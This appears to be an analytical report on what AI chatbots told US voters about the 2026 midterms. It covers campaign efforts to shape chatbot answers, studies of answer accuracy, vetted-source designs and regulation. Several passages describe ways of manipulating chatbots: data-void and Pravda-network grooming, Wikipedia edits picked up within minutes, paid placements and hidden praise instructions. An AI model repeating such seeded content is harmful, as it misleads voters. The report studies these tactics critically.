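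Switching off web search matters because grooming through training would work without it. According to an appendix by Alyukov and colleagues, all the chatbots in their study could search the web and determined when to do so, so the study is better evidence about retrieval than about training. The developers of TildeOpen removed the Pravda network's sites from their training data because of the risk, and believed they were the first to do so. Training a second copy of the model on unfiltered data, then asking both about the network's stories, would directly test whether the filter made a difference.

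The evidence so far favours data voids as the reason chatbots retrieve false stories. The Talarico answers fit that explanation too, since they require only a new accusation and a day without news coverage, not a network of sites. The 5% of answers in one small study is too little evidence to tell whether flooding affects what models learn in training.

If volume is the problem, AI companies can block the sites responsible, and researchers already keep lists of them. Blocking those sites would not have stopped the Talarico story, which came from an X account that was about a month old and on none of the lists. A chatbot could have flagged the story only by detecting how little evidence supported it.

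## Candidates who write their web pages for chatbots

Dustin Lloyd, a 33-year-old Army veteran, ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. People in his community knew him well, but chatbots gave only basic information and left out his focus on helping small businesses. He published a page of questions and answers about himself on his campaign website. According to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), the chatbots' later answers connected his personal history to his policy goals.

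One chatbot's advice also changed in Lloyd's favour after he edited his website. It had earlier answered the same question by recommending that primary voters support his opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses.

Lloyd was following advice from CampSight, a tool that the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund launched in June. CampSight questions chatbots every day, posing as different kinds of voters, and then tells a campaign what to change. It rated Lloyd's website and his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia as weak, and recommended posting threads on the discussion site Reddit. Lloyd told NOTUS, a political news outlet whose story ran in Stocktonia, that the tool also suggested better wording for his policy pages. It also suggested adding code to help chatbots pick up the site.

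The switch from Lakins to Lloyd is weak evidence that the page worked, because chatbots often change their answers anyway. The Center for Campaign Innovation, a conservative nonprofit, collected 3,816 chatbot answers about candidates for Congress and scored each for how favourable it was. When its researchers repeated a question to the same chatbot, the scores matched only 66% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026). A proper test would involve asking the question many times before and after the edit, and doing the same for a candidate who had changed nothing.

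The new description of Lloyd is easier to attribute to his page. State legislative primaries get little coverage, so his page may be the only one that links his life to his policies.

It is also surprising that a chatbot recommended anyone, because when Evertune asked six AI tools "who should I vote for" in July, none would name a candidate. But Jordan Haines, Run for Something's chief technology officer, says in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) that chatbots are "surprisingly willing" to recommend and rank candidates. The wording of the question may explain the difference. The sample question on CampSight's website comes from a voter who is "liberal, focused on affordability", and a chatbot can treat that as a request to match candidates to stated preferences.

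### What campaigns did in 2026

Chatbots left some candidates out of their answers, a more basic problem than Lloyd's. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board seat that some chatbots said was not a real office. He arranged Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race. In Mississippi, chatbots for a while omitted the Democrat when asked who was running for the US Senate. Amanda Litman, a co-founder of Run for Something, blamed a lack of well-structured information rather than "malicious censorship".

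Two former chief analytics officers of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign built Caucus AI, a tool that tracks what ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok say about candidates. It stores the answers and shows which sources the chatbots used, according to a spring 2026 story by NOTUS. By July it covered every candidate for the Senate, the House and governor. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that somebody should keep such records continuously, because without them scholars cannot study how past answers affected a vote. Caucus AI's archive could provide some of those records, though it belongs to a company whose business is helping campaigns influence chatbots.

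In one experiment, Caucus AI added text to Wikipedia and found it in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes later. The company concluded that candidates could already insert their own information "quickly, unvetted and without anyone on the other side watching". That may be too strong for well-known politicians, whose Wikipedia pages have many watchers, and campaign operatives told NOTUS that Wikipedia was already harder for them to edit than other sites. Caucus AI also found that three chatbots quoted "Fish. Family. Freedom.", the slogan of Mary Peltola, the Democratic Senate candidate in Alaska. Its co-founder Meg Schwenzfeier said the company didn't yet know why chatbots repeat some messages and not others.

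Campaign groups have used the same methods against opponents. American Bridge, a liberal group that collects damaging information about Republican candidates, began a serious effort in 2025 to publish its research in a form that chatbots can easily find.

Most of the documented work is by Democrats. A spokesperson for the Senate Republicans' campaign committee told NOTUS that campaigns that ignored language models risked falling behind, but did not describe any programme run by the committee. NOTUS looked in June for a right-leaning equivalent of CampSight and found none. This is only weak evidence that Republicans were doing less, because consultants can sell the same service privately.

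*US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story from October carried by The Jerusalem Post, describes a proposal from the Texas firm Visigent to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent suggested creating hundreds of policy pages and citations for chatbots to find, paying for placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and producing material for YouTube and Reddit. It would keep altering the content until chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform. Reuters did not establish that Minogue's campaign adopted the plan, and the campaign did not respond to its questions. Visigent had six political campaigns as clients but would not name them.

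It is unclear how much candidates gain from any of this. In the Center for Campaign Innovation's study, 55% of answers cited a campaign website. The average answer had six or seven links, about one to a campaign site and two to the regional press. Answers that cited a candidate's own website were no more favourable to the candidate than others. The study compared existing answers, so it can't show what happens when a candidate rewrites a page.

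Practitioners disagree about which sites matter. Litman said that chatbots cited Facebook far less than Reddit. But *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports that, at a meeting about California's June primary, people who had monitored the chatbots named Facebook as one of the most cited sites. The Higher Ground Institute, which supports the use of AI in campaigns, held the meeting. Its affiliate Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for Democratic campaigns, published the debrief. Both accounts could be right about different races or weeks, in which case advice based on last month's citations may be of little use.

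### The Evertune study

Orchestra, a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats, commissioned Evertune to study what chatbots tell voters about the parties and one Senate race. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 prompts about politics a week. Evertune describes that figure more narrowly, as the approximate number of weekly prompts about Republicans or Democrats in August, and estimates that about 40,000 a week concerned the midterms. Between 70% and 85% of the people asking about these subjects used ChatGPT.

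These figures come from EverPanel, a collection of more than 150 million conversations between users and chatbots. They look low compared with survey results. Pew's October result implies that about 20 million adults were using chatbots for election information. If each had asked one question over ten weeks, that would be 2 million questions a week, fifty times Evertune's midterm figure. People ask more in October than in August, and a question that only names a candidate may not count as one about the midterms. Still, 650,000 is better read as a count of one kind of prompt than as the total number of political questions.

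The study's other findings come from 63,000 prompts that Evertune itself ran in July. Evertune asked about the main issues in Georgia's Senate race and where Democratic senator Jon Ossoff and Republican congressman Mike Collins stood on them. Chatbots mostly cited news coverage, but when they cited campaign material, Ossoff had the advantage. The study found that chatbots "repeatedly return to Ossoff pages" because the pages were "detailed" and "clearly labeled".

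A comparison of two candidates is not enough to support the word "because". Ossoff was also the incumbent, with a longer Senate record for other pages to describe and link to. Evertune could have isolated the effect of the layout by giving a model two versions of the same Ossoff policy, one labelled and one not. Ossoff's advantage was in citations, and NOTUS does not report that the answers described him more favourably.

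The study gave Republicans the advantage on the economy. Chatbots presented the Republican argument, which combines more energy production with cheaper government, as a coherent whole. They did not consistently combine the Democratic arguments, which the study called "fragmented". A coherent argument isn't necessarily correct or popular, however. The study suggested that scattered answers may reflect a party's lack of a consistent message, a lack of published material supporting it, or both. That is plausible, but Republicans also held the presidency, and an administration puts its party's message into official documents every day. An opposition party without a single leader would probably sound more fragmented in newspapers too.

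The study's recommendations could bring business to the firms behind it. It urged campaigns to state candidates' positions on each issue more clearly online, use their websites for more than fundraising, and write material that "starts with a problem", as voters' questions do. Evertune sells generative engine optimisation, and Orchestra sells communications advice. David Plouffe, a Democratic strategist, advised the project. The finding about economic messages is unflattering to Democrats, so it doesn't look like party propaganda, but it could give the party a reason to buy the firms' services. The firms' commercial interest is more reason to doubt the study's advice than to doubt its count of which pages chatbots cited, which another company could check.

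### Where informing a chatbot ends

Run for Something (2026), a June press release, presents CampSight as a way to give voters accurate information and curb misinformation. The sales page, Run for Something Action's *CampSight*, tells candidates that they can "control your campaign's AI narrative" and that they need to "be described favorably". Wanting a favourable description is normal in politics, and a campaign leaflet seeks one openly. Influence becomes manipulation when it depends on voters being unable to see where a claim came from or what it leaves out. Three tests help to distinguish the two: whether a page discloses who is behind it, whether it is accurate, and whether it was written for human readers.

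Disclosure is easy on a candidate's own website but harder on Reddit. A thread under Lloyd's name would be ordinary campaigning, whereas the same thread from an anonymous account would look like a neighbour's opinion. Visigent's plan to pay for placements on trusted websites also makes disclosure harder, since a chatbot may repeat the text without any "sponsored" label. Even when a page is labelled honestly, a chatbot can misrepresent it. In *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, Gehrke, a Democratic researcher, describes AI answers in one state that cited a campaign advertisement as a factual source on the opposing candidate's economic policy. The advertiser hadn't hidden anything, so the error was the chatbot's.

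Many candidates also use AI without discussing it publicly, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026). Failing to disclose AI use matters less on a campaign website than in a voter guide. Politicians have long used speechwriters, and a candidate is answerable for the text no matter who drafted it. No candidate is answerable for the text of a voter guide, so its readers need to know whether a person checked it.

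Accuracy is the most important test, but campaigns are poor judges of it. Susan Labandibar volunteers for a project that helps Democratic state legislative candidates with chatbots, and says the project tries to make chatbots' descriptions of the candidates more accurate. But one of the complaints in *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers* (Labandibar, 2026) is that ChatGPT would not hold Republicans responsible for high petrol prices, which is a political judgement rather than a factual error.

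Labandibar makes a better point about ChatGPT's "neutral" comparisons of candidates. These comparisons list the incumbent's committee posts and bills, then mention that the challenger has no such record. Every statement can be true and the comparison can still favour the incumbent. Labandibar concludes that ChatGPT is "programmed to favor incumbents", but the cause could be that incumbents have more material online. If so, a challenger who publishes more is correcting an imbalance.

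The test about human readers is the hardest to apply. Higher Ground Labs reports that long, detailed text does well with models "even when it would never hold a human's attention". Run for Something's website has a file for language models that lists the group's press releases with links and short extracts. Hardly any voters would read the file, but it doesn't deceive anyone. A fairer test is whether the publisher would be happy for voters to read the page and whether it matches what the campaign tells them elsewhere. A file of press releases passes this test. Hundreds of overlapping policy pages probably fail, because a voter needs only one page on housing and the others are there to fill search results. Hidden instructions for a chatbot to praise a candidate would clearly fail.

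Repeated testing is another grey area. Both CampSight and Visigent offer to check chatbots' answers after each change. A candidate with a settled housing policy who rewrites the page until chatbots describe the policy correctly is informing them. But a candidate who tries different claims and keeps whichever gets the best ranking is choosing what to say based on rankings, and may not notice when a claim stops being true.

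The table applies the three tests to Lloyd, Ossoff and two versions of the Ballot Brief.

| Page | Does it disclose who is behind it? | Is it accurate? | Is it for human readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's questions and answers | Yes, it is on his campaign website | No reported errors, but no published check | Yes, voters might ask the same questions |
| Ossoff's issue pages | Yes, they are on his campaign website | Evertune reported on citations, not accuracy | Yes, clear labels help people too |
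| Ballot Brief home page, June | No owner or editor, and no mention of AI | No, most Senate entries had errors | Partly; it had a ballot lookup, but also pages meant to help search engines |
| Ballot Brief lookup page, October | It disclosed the use of AI | It claimed to take names from certified lists; profiles elsewhere on the site had mistakes | Yes, people could look up their ballots |

On this evidence, Lloyd and Ossoff were informing chatbots. Lloyd's case is still uncomfortable in one respect, because a voter who received the recommendation might not have realised that it rested partly on Lloyd's own account of himself. Lloyd could do little about that, but the chatbot could have solved it by adding "according to his campaign website".

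The Ballot Brief did worse on accuracy and, in June, on disclosure, but that does not make it manipulative, since nobody has documented an attempt to steer voters. A careless publisher can mislead more people than a manipulative one, and the remedy is to check the facts rather than look for a motive. The Alaska Navigator is much closer to manipulation because its partisan funding was hidden, even though the vote it reported was real.

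### Who benefits

Run for Something argues that tools like CampSight let candidates with small budgets compete using methods once available only to big campaigns. Little-known candidates do have the most to gain, since a good page about a school board candidate may have no competition. Lloyd had little outside help and called CampSight "very affordable". CampSight costs campaigns $9 to $250 a month, according to *为成“首选”，美政治候选人为AI模型精心设计竞选信息* (尧, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters investigation.

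Tom Steyer also fared poorly in chatbot answers, despite spending more than $200 million of his own money in California's primary for governor. Run for Something found that chatbots ranked him sixth among candidates on affordability, the cost of living and education funding. He finished third in the primary, higher than the chatbots ranked him. The ranking cannot show that chatbot answers contributed to his defeat, although Stocktonia's story treats them as a factor.

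The opposing argument is that this work favours campaigns with staff and money. Lloyd said he was "constantly working on it every day", and many candidates for local office have jobs and no employees. A Republican strategist told NOTUS that campaigns already had so many daily challenges that chatbots seemed less urgent. Richer campaigns can pay someone else to do the work. Visigent charges political clients at least $5,000 a month, and up to $50,000 with paid media and placements. Its presentation also listed a possible success fee of $200,000. CampSight also offers statewide and federal campaigns custom prices and a dedicated strategist. Experts told the New York Times that well-financed candidates might eventually publish a much wider range of material for chatbots to repeat.

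Both arguments are right, but about different goals. Getting a chatbot to list a race correctly is cheap, and spending more adds little once every candidate appears. A correct list also helps every candidate, which is why the Denver candidate could arrange profiles for his opponents without hurting himself. But candidates have to compete for a chatbot's recommendation. If Lloyd's page did win him the recommendation, it took it from Lakins, who could respond with a page of her own. Each side then has a reason to keep spending, and the candidate with more staff can do so for longer.

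Even large campaigns have so far neglected an easy way to reach chatbots. During California's primary, chatbots constantly cited the Secretary of State's page of candidate statements, but only one of the four candidates for governor whom the Higher Ground participants tracked had submitted a statement.

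## Official and vetted sources

Chatbots found California's candidate statements, an official source, without help from any campaign. In 2026, four organisations tested how well chatbots answer election questions and examined the sources the chatbots cited. None was looking for pages planted to mislead chatbots, so the error rates they measured are a baseline for judging how much harm a site like the Ballot Brief adds.

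### How often chatbots cite election offices

In June, ISD asked six AI models ordinary voting questions, such as whether someone else can return a voter's ballot. The questions covered ten states and were in English and Spanish. Government websites supplied 60% of the links in the answers, and civic nonprofits supplied another 25%. None of the models tended to cite partisan sites. GPT-5.5 took 95% of its links from government websites, while Gemini took 38% from them and cited nonprofits and commercial sites more.

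States United found a lower share in its main round of tests, in January and February. State and local governments supplied 41.5% of the links, and nonprofits it considered trustworthy supplied 23.6%. One reason is that it also asked about candidates. ChatGPT's answers about races for governor averaged 5.6 Wikipedia links each, and almost no answer about candidates linked directly to a state election site. Chatbots therefore link to official sources much less often when asked about candidates, the subject that most of the chatbot users in Pew's election survey had asked about.

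ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's AI did so in 55.6% of its answers during the period when it still wrote summaries. ChatGPT's rate was 88.2% for questions about the nearest polling place and 33.6% for all other questions. It did not have the voter's address, so it could do little with polling place questions except recommend the official lookup.

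After Google switched to lists of links, States United recorded a rate of 0%. That figure exaggerates the change, because the lists still contained between one and two state government links on average. However, Google no longer included text telling voters which link was the official one. When the researchers asked Google's AI the reason for the switch, it replied that the change would reduce errors and make search more profitable. A chatbot has no reliable knowledge of its maker's decisions, so the reply is poor evidence of Google's motives.

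### Why the error rates range from zero to a third

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, gave chatbots a harder test for its brief *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Its researchers posed as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories and kept arguing when the chatbots disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, but a third of the responses had a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. Half had at least one of these problems, so about one in six had both. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, one of the brief's seven co-authors, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

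The fourth test was the Forum AI evaluation that Anchor Change cited. Its 3,136 prompts covered all kinds of news, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's.

| Study | Questions | Chatbots | Scoring | Main result |
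|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISD | For each of ten states, 15 ordinary questions and 5 that assumed false or misleading claims, in two languages | Six models; 2,400 answers | Analysts compared ordinary answers with official rules, with help from an AI model, which scored the rest | Ordinary questions in English: 6% of answers false, 6% outdated, 16% incomplete |
| States United, main round | Registration, voting, dates and candidates, mostly in three states | ChatGPT and Google's AI; 402 answers | Researchers checked facts against official sites and counted omissions separately | No factual errors; 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor incomplete |
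| Brennan Center, as described to Hendrix | Conspiracy theories about elections | Major chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity | Researchers checked both facts and citations | A third of answers had a factual error |
| Forum AI | News of all kinds, including elections | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok; 12,542 answers | AI judges imitated a panel of experts | Nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error |

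Much of the difference comes from what counts as an error. ISD's results alone could support a rate of 6% (false answers), 12% (false or outdated) or 29% (anything short of accurate and complete). ISD treats the 12% as the answers that could seriously mislead a voter. But it also scores an answer as "incomplete" if a missing step could make the voter lose a ballot or miss a deadline, so the share of answers that could lose someone their vote is probably above 12%.

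Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. Suppose that each factual claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty has about a 33% chance. A reply that gives one registration deadline makes far fewer claims than a rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, which includes dates, court cases and vote counts. This could explain much of the gap between the States United and Brennan Center results, even if the error rate per claim was the same in both tests.

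The questions also differed in difficulty. States United asked for basic facts, such as the date of the general election. ISD chose states because they had recent rule changes or lawsuits. Each of its six models told Pennsylvanians, in at least one of the two languages, that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could by itself invalidate a postal ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Forum AI included Iran and the economy among its topics "relevant" to voting. In one of its examples, Gemini put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. An error like that could affect a person's opinion of a politician but would not mislead them about where to vote.

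The 0% from States United is also less precise than it looks. Its percentages imply that ChatGPT gave about 160 answers. If 2% of ChatGPT's answers to such questions were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about one time in 25. Google's lists of links had no prose, so they could hardly contain errors.

Forum AI reported that 90% of answers about the midterms had a serious flaw, meaning a factual error, a partisan slant or a link to a foreign state-controlled outlet. This is hard to reconcile with its other results. Across all subjects, almost a quarter of answers failed the test for slant and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer had two of these problems, those shares and the 36% with factual errors would total only about 75%. Either the election answers were far more slanted than the rest, or the 90% includes other weaknesses, such as links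 to businesses. The 36% is more useful, although it depends on AI judges that agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. Anthropic responded that it would welcome the chance to review the data.

The two largest studies produced similar rankings of chatbot accuracy. In ISD's test, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary English questions, Gemini to 84%, Grok to 66% and Claude to 64%. Forum AI found errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. The studies used very different methods, so ChatGPT and Gemini probably are more accurate than Claude and Grok. Neither study included Copilot, which cited the Ballot Brief most often.

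Spanish speakers got worse answers from every model. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of the English ones, mostly because the Spanish answers left out deadlines or exceptions.

### Why good sources do not guarantee good answers

Claude scored highest on average for source quality in Forum AI's evaluation, yet more than four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. A chatbot can still make mistakes at several points after finding a reliable publisher.

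The official page may be out of date or hard to find. Arizona voters whose signature does not match the one on file have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Five of the six models ISD tested gave the old deadline of five business days. The models' scores were unusually close together in Arizona, and ISD suggests this is because the current rules are hard to find online. If so, deleting old election office pages would help more than improving the models.

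Sometimes a model has access to the right rule and leaves it out. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on postal ballots, but officials can check the signature instead if the number is missing. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, 9 mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained the signature check.

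Failing to find the right page is still the larger problem in at least one study of news questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots with 2,100 questions about the day's events, asked in six regions and languages. The researchers traced more than 70% of the errors to retrieval, and when a model found a correct source, it often extracted the correct answer. ISD's results suggest the same, since only a third of the answers without citations were complete.

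Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, removed the search step and gave three models a short passage about a party's position, taken from official voting guides for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They then asked the models what the party thought. Other AI models checked whether each answer was faithful to the passage, neutral in tone and suitably confident. In the German test, the average score was 97% when the passage was clear. It fell to 86% when the relevant passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when two passages contradicted each other.

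In another version, the researchers secretly replaced the party's position with that of an ideologically distant opponent. The scores stayed within a percentage point of the original 97%, so the models relayed a false position about as faithfully as a true one. This is encouraging for anyone who can supply a chatbot with accurate pages, but it also suggests that a chatbot could repeat an error on the Ballot Brief.

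Restricting a chatbot's sources may not stop it from answering from its training. When the relevant passages were missing, GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash, a Chinese model, usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing, but often answered from their training anyway. Most of these answers were right (93% for Claude and 79% for Qwen), probably because the training data included plenty about national parties. It would include much less about a candidate for county commission.

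### A chatbot with an approved list

Researchers at the University of Maryland's GEIS Lab have built a chatbot about voting in Montgomery County in the 2026 midterms. *VIOLETS* describes the design, which limits both what the model reads and what it can link to.

The team first copied the websites of the state and county election boards and kept only pages about the 2026 election. Software cut this text into pieces of about 512 tokens, or a few hundred words each, and turned each piece into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a voter asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and compares it with every piece. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers if each is drawn as an arrow:

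cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the question and b is a piece of text. A value near 1 means the two arrows point in almost the same direction, so the question and the text are probably about the same thing. The seven closest pieces go to the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with instructions and the conversation so far.

One check then removes any link that is not on a list of approved official addresses. Another sends the question to a person for review if the retrieved text is not enough to answer it.

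The first check would have kept the Ballot Brief out of the citations, but it works only on links. If the model added a false sentence from its training, the check could delete a bad link beside it and leave the sentence in place, so the restricted reading material and the human review are more important protections than the list of addresses. Human review also makes the design hard to scale. Reviewers might manage one county's questions in the week before an election, but a national chatbot would need an enormous staff.

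Before releasing the chatbot, the team planned to have one AI model write typical voter questions and another score the answers for truthfulness. The baseline was GPT-4o-mini without the official pages, which is a weak comparison because ordinary commercial chatbots in 2026 can search the web. The team also planned a randomised trial with Montgomery County residents at the November election, comparing people who used the chatbot with people who searched official information themselves and people who did neither.

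VIOLETS treats questions about candidates as outside its scope. The team's example questions for testing its limits include "Who is running for Senate in Virginia?" and "Who should I vote for?" An approved list is easiest to write for the rules of voting, where one office is legally responsible for the answer.

### Experiments with vetted guides

Two experiments from the 2024 election covered what was on the ballot. In the first, Stanford Impact Labs reports, 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either an AI guide built on Ballotpedia's pages or whatever source they preferred. People with the AI guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party's supporters, and the candidates they chose matched their policy views better. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI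 voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) also reports that a significant portion of US adults in a national survey were open to using AI for voter information.

A voter's rating of "accurate" doesn't show that the guide is accurate, since people who know enough to spot a wrong committee post would have little need for it. The better match between voters' views and the candidates they chose is stronger evidence, because it is measured against their own stated preferences. People who say they intend to vote also may not vote.

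The second experiment did test knowledge. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 Californians and assigned each to one of three statewide ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties. Half could question BallotBot, a chatbot that drew on the state's official voter guide, while the other half had the same guide as a web page. Everyone then answered five questions with their source still open, earning 20 cents for each correct answer.

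| Outcome | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, basic questions | 82% | No significant difference |
| Correct answers, in-depth questions | 76% | 89% |
| Very sure of a wrong answer, in-depth questions | 25% | 11% |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Looked up another ballot measure afterwards | 7% | 12% |

Readers could quickly find the basic answers on the first page or two of the guide, and BallotBot users took about five seconds longer on them. For questions whose answers were further into the guide, BallotBot reduced the share of wrong answers from 24% to 11%.

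The advantage was gone a week later, when the two groups did equally well on a similar quiz without either source to consult. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on whether people reported voting or how they voted on the measures. Only 913 of the original participants completed that final survey, so the study could have missed a small effect.

Neither experiment shows that an approved list makes a chatbot more accurate. In the BallotBot study, both groups had the same official text, so the gain came from being able to ask questions. In the Ballotpedia study, the groups differed in both source and format, so nobody can tell which mattered. To measure the effect of the list, researchers would have to give one group a chatbot that searches the open web and another the same chatbot restricted to vetted pages, then check the answers against official records.

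For a planned follow-up, the Stanford team is working with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose AI assistant uses ballot data from Democracy Works, another nonprofit, along with Ballotpedia and Congress.gov. The team intends to compare the assistant's accuracy and neutrality with those of leading general models. Ballotpedia's director of technology operations and VoteMate's chief executive are both on the project team, so it would help to have outsiders score the answers.

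### What an approved list leaves out

BallotBot had four or five pages of official text about each measure, including arguments from both sides. No such document exists for most school board or judicial candidates. Ballotpedia is much broader, but it has gaps too. The Denver transit board candidate had to get his race listed there.

A restricted chatbot has to leave some of these questions unanswered. Suppose people ask 100 questions about county races. A chatbot that can use the whole web might answer 90 and get 15 wrong, while a restricted one might answer 40 and get 1 wrong. In this invented example, the open chatbot gives 36 more correct answers and 14 more false ones. Which is better depends on what people do when they get no answer. The restricted chatbot is safer if they call the election office or look for the candidates' own websites, but less clearly so if they skip the race or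 vote for a familiar name.

A list also keeps out good new sites. One finalised in August would exclude any voter guide started in September, whether by a careful local reporter or a careless publisher with an AI tool. Established guides would have less reason to improve if no newcomer could reach the audience. One solution is to publish the conditions for joining, such as a named editor, a corrections page and a record of where each fact came from. The Ballot Brief's June site would have failed because it named nobody, but its owner could have fixed that in an afternoon. Checking twenty profiles against official records would be a better test than reading any "about" page.

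Companies could also use the list to rank sources instead of excluding them. States United recommends that chatbots prioritize state and local election offices over Wikipedia and news media for election questions. A chatbot could then use an unlisted site when nothing better exists and add the kind of warning about thin sourcing that Brandt proposed. In Peters and colleagues' results, models stated the limits of vague evidence only 61% of the time, which suggests that chatbots may not give such a warning on their own.

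### Who decides what counts as reliable

Whoever writes the list gains influence over what millions of voters read. Writing it involves many judgements, as the categories in the States United study show. The study classed the League of Women Voters as a trustworthy nonprofit, and put Reddit and YouTube in a "mixed and unreliable" group with the conservative organisation Turning Point USA. Each decision can be defended, but election officials also answer questions on Reddit and post videos on YouTube, and a company that copied these categories would block those answers and videos.

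Official sources can also be unreliable. Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's test led to Justice Department and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) pages that the Trump administration had taken down. He did not know what chatbots should do if once-trusted agencies started publishing false information about elections. Because states and counties run US elections, a list of vetted sources could rank their offices above federal agencies on questions about voting. This would reduce the problem but not solve it, because the chief election official in many states is a party politician.

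Europe has had voting guides for years. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, for example, asks people for their views on a set of issues and shows which parties agree with them. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, point out that the makers of such guides influence the result by choosing which issues to include, but nearly always publish their method. Critics can then recalculate the results with different issues or weights.

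A general chatbot offers no such opportunity. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in 2025 and asked it to recommend a party to each. They compared its choices with those of a standard formula, which measures how far a voter is from each party on each issue and gives more weight to the issues the voter cares about. Gemini and the formula agreed for just under 70% of the voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and BSW. The researchers could measure this tilt but could not trace its cause.

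The best argument for a published list is that a chatbot left to search the open web still has its sources chosen by company rules, which are unpublished. An excluded publisher can at least challenge a public list. Publishing the list may also help with trust. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a German study of a voting advice chatbot, many participants cited the chatbot's failure to disclose its sources and training as a reason not to trust it.

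### What AI companies did for the midterms

Anthropic's main safeguard is a banner outside the chatbot's answer. When a user asks Claude about an election, the banner directs them to TurboVote, a service from Democracy Works with voting information for each area. States United recommends that other companies also use banners, because a banner is there even if the generated text is wrong. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly argues that the most useful thing companies can do is connect people directly to the most important sources, such as the site where they can register.

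OpenAI also formed a partnership with Democracy Works. ISD warns that its June tests may not fully reflect what either company gained from these arrangements, because it reached most of the models through the interface for software developers, which may lack the safeguards in the companies' own apps. Such a test would not show a banner, so the 64% for Claude describes the model's text. A voter using the app would also have seen the banner, which offered a way to check that text.

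Google's switch to lists of links protects voters from errors in a summary, but leaves them to work out which of nearly ten links to trust.

Earlier promises are a reason to check whether such measures work. In January 2024, OpenAI pledged to direct people with voting questions to CanIVote.org, an official information site. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that none of the GPT-4 responses its researchers collected mentioned the site. The major AI companies also signed an accord on protecting elections in Munich that year. Norden told Hendrix that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that he had seen no recent reports on whether the companies were keeping their promises.

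The 2026 measures would do little for someone who asks about a candidate's record, such as whether Jon Husted supported a bill. The companies should at least be able to complete their lists of candidates by asking their existing partner, Democracy Works, for its data on what is on each voter's ballot. VoteMate already uses this data. Candidates' records and positions would still have to come from another source.

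### Rules in the United States and the European Union

American companies can largely decide which election sources their chatbots use. According to ISD, companies don't have to report how reliably their AI models handle elections. State laws on advanced AI, such as California's SB 53, focus on catastrophic risks like cyberattacks and mass casualties. ISD wants lawmakers to require companies to assess risks to democracy as well, and to give independent researchers access to data.

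On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a draft policy that could affect approved lists. It concerns AI companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". The FTC argued that this may deceive customers, because the companies advertise their products as accurate. A policy statement explains how an agency reads existing law but doesn't create new law. If the FTC acted on this one, a company that quietly removed one party's sources while advertising neutrality would be an obvious target. A company that published its list and its criteria would have a better defence.

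An opinion article in The New Republic (2026) objects that the Trump administration would decide what counts as ideological. It notes that the draft mentions Elon Musk's company xAI only for its advertising, although xAI had repeatedly adjusted Grok in line with Musk's views. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general had already used a similar theory to demand information from four companies whose chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The article is openly hostile to the administration, but these examples can be checked. They suggest that a company might drop a reliable source from its list to avoid a dispute with the government, even if the government would lose in court.

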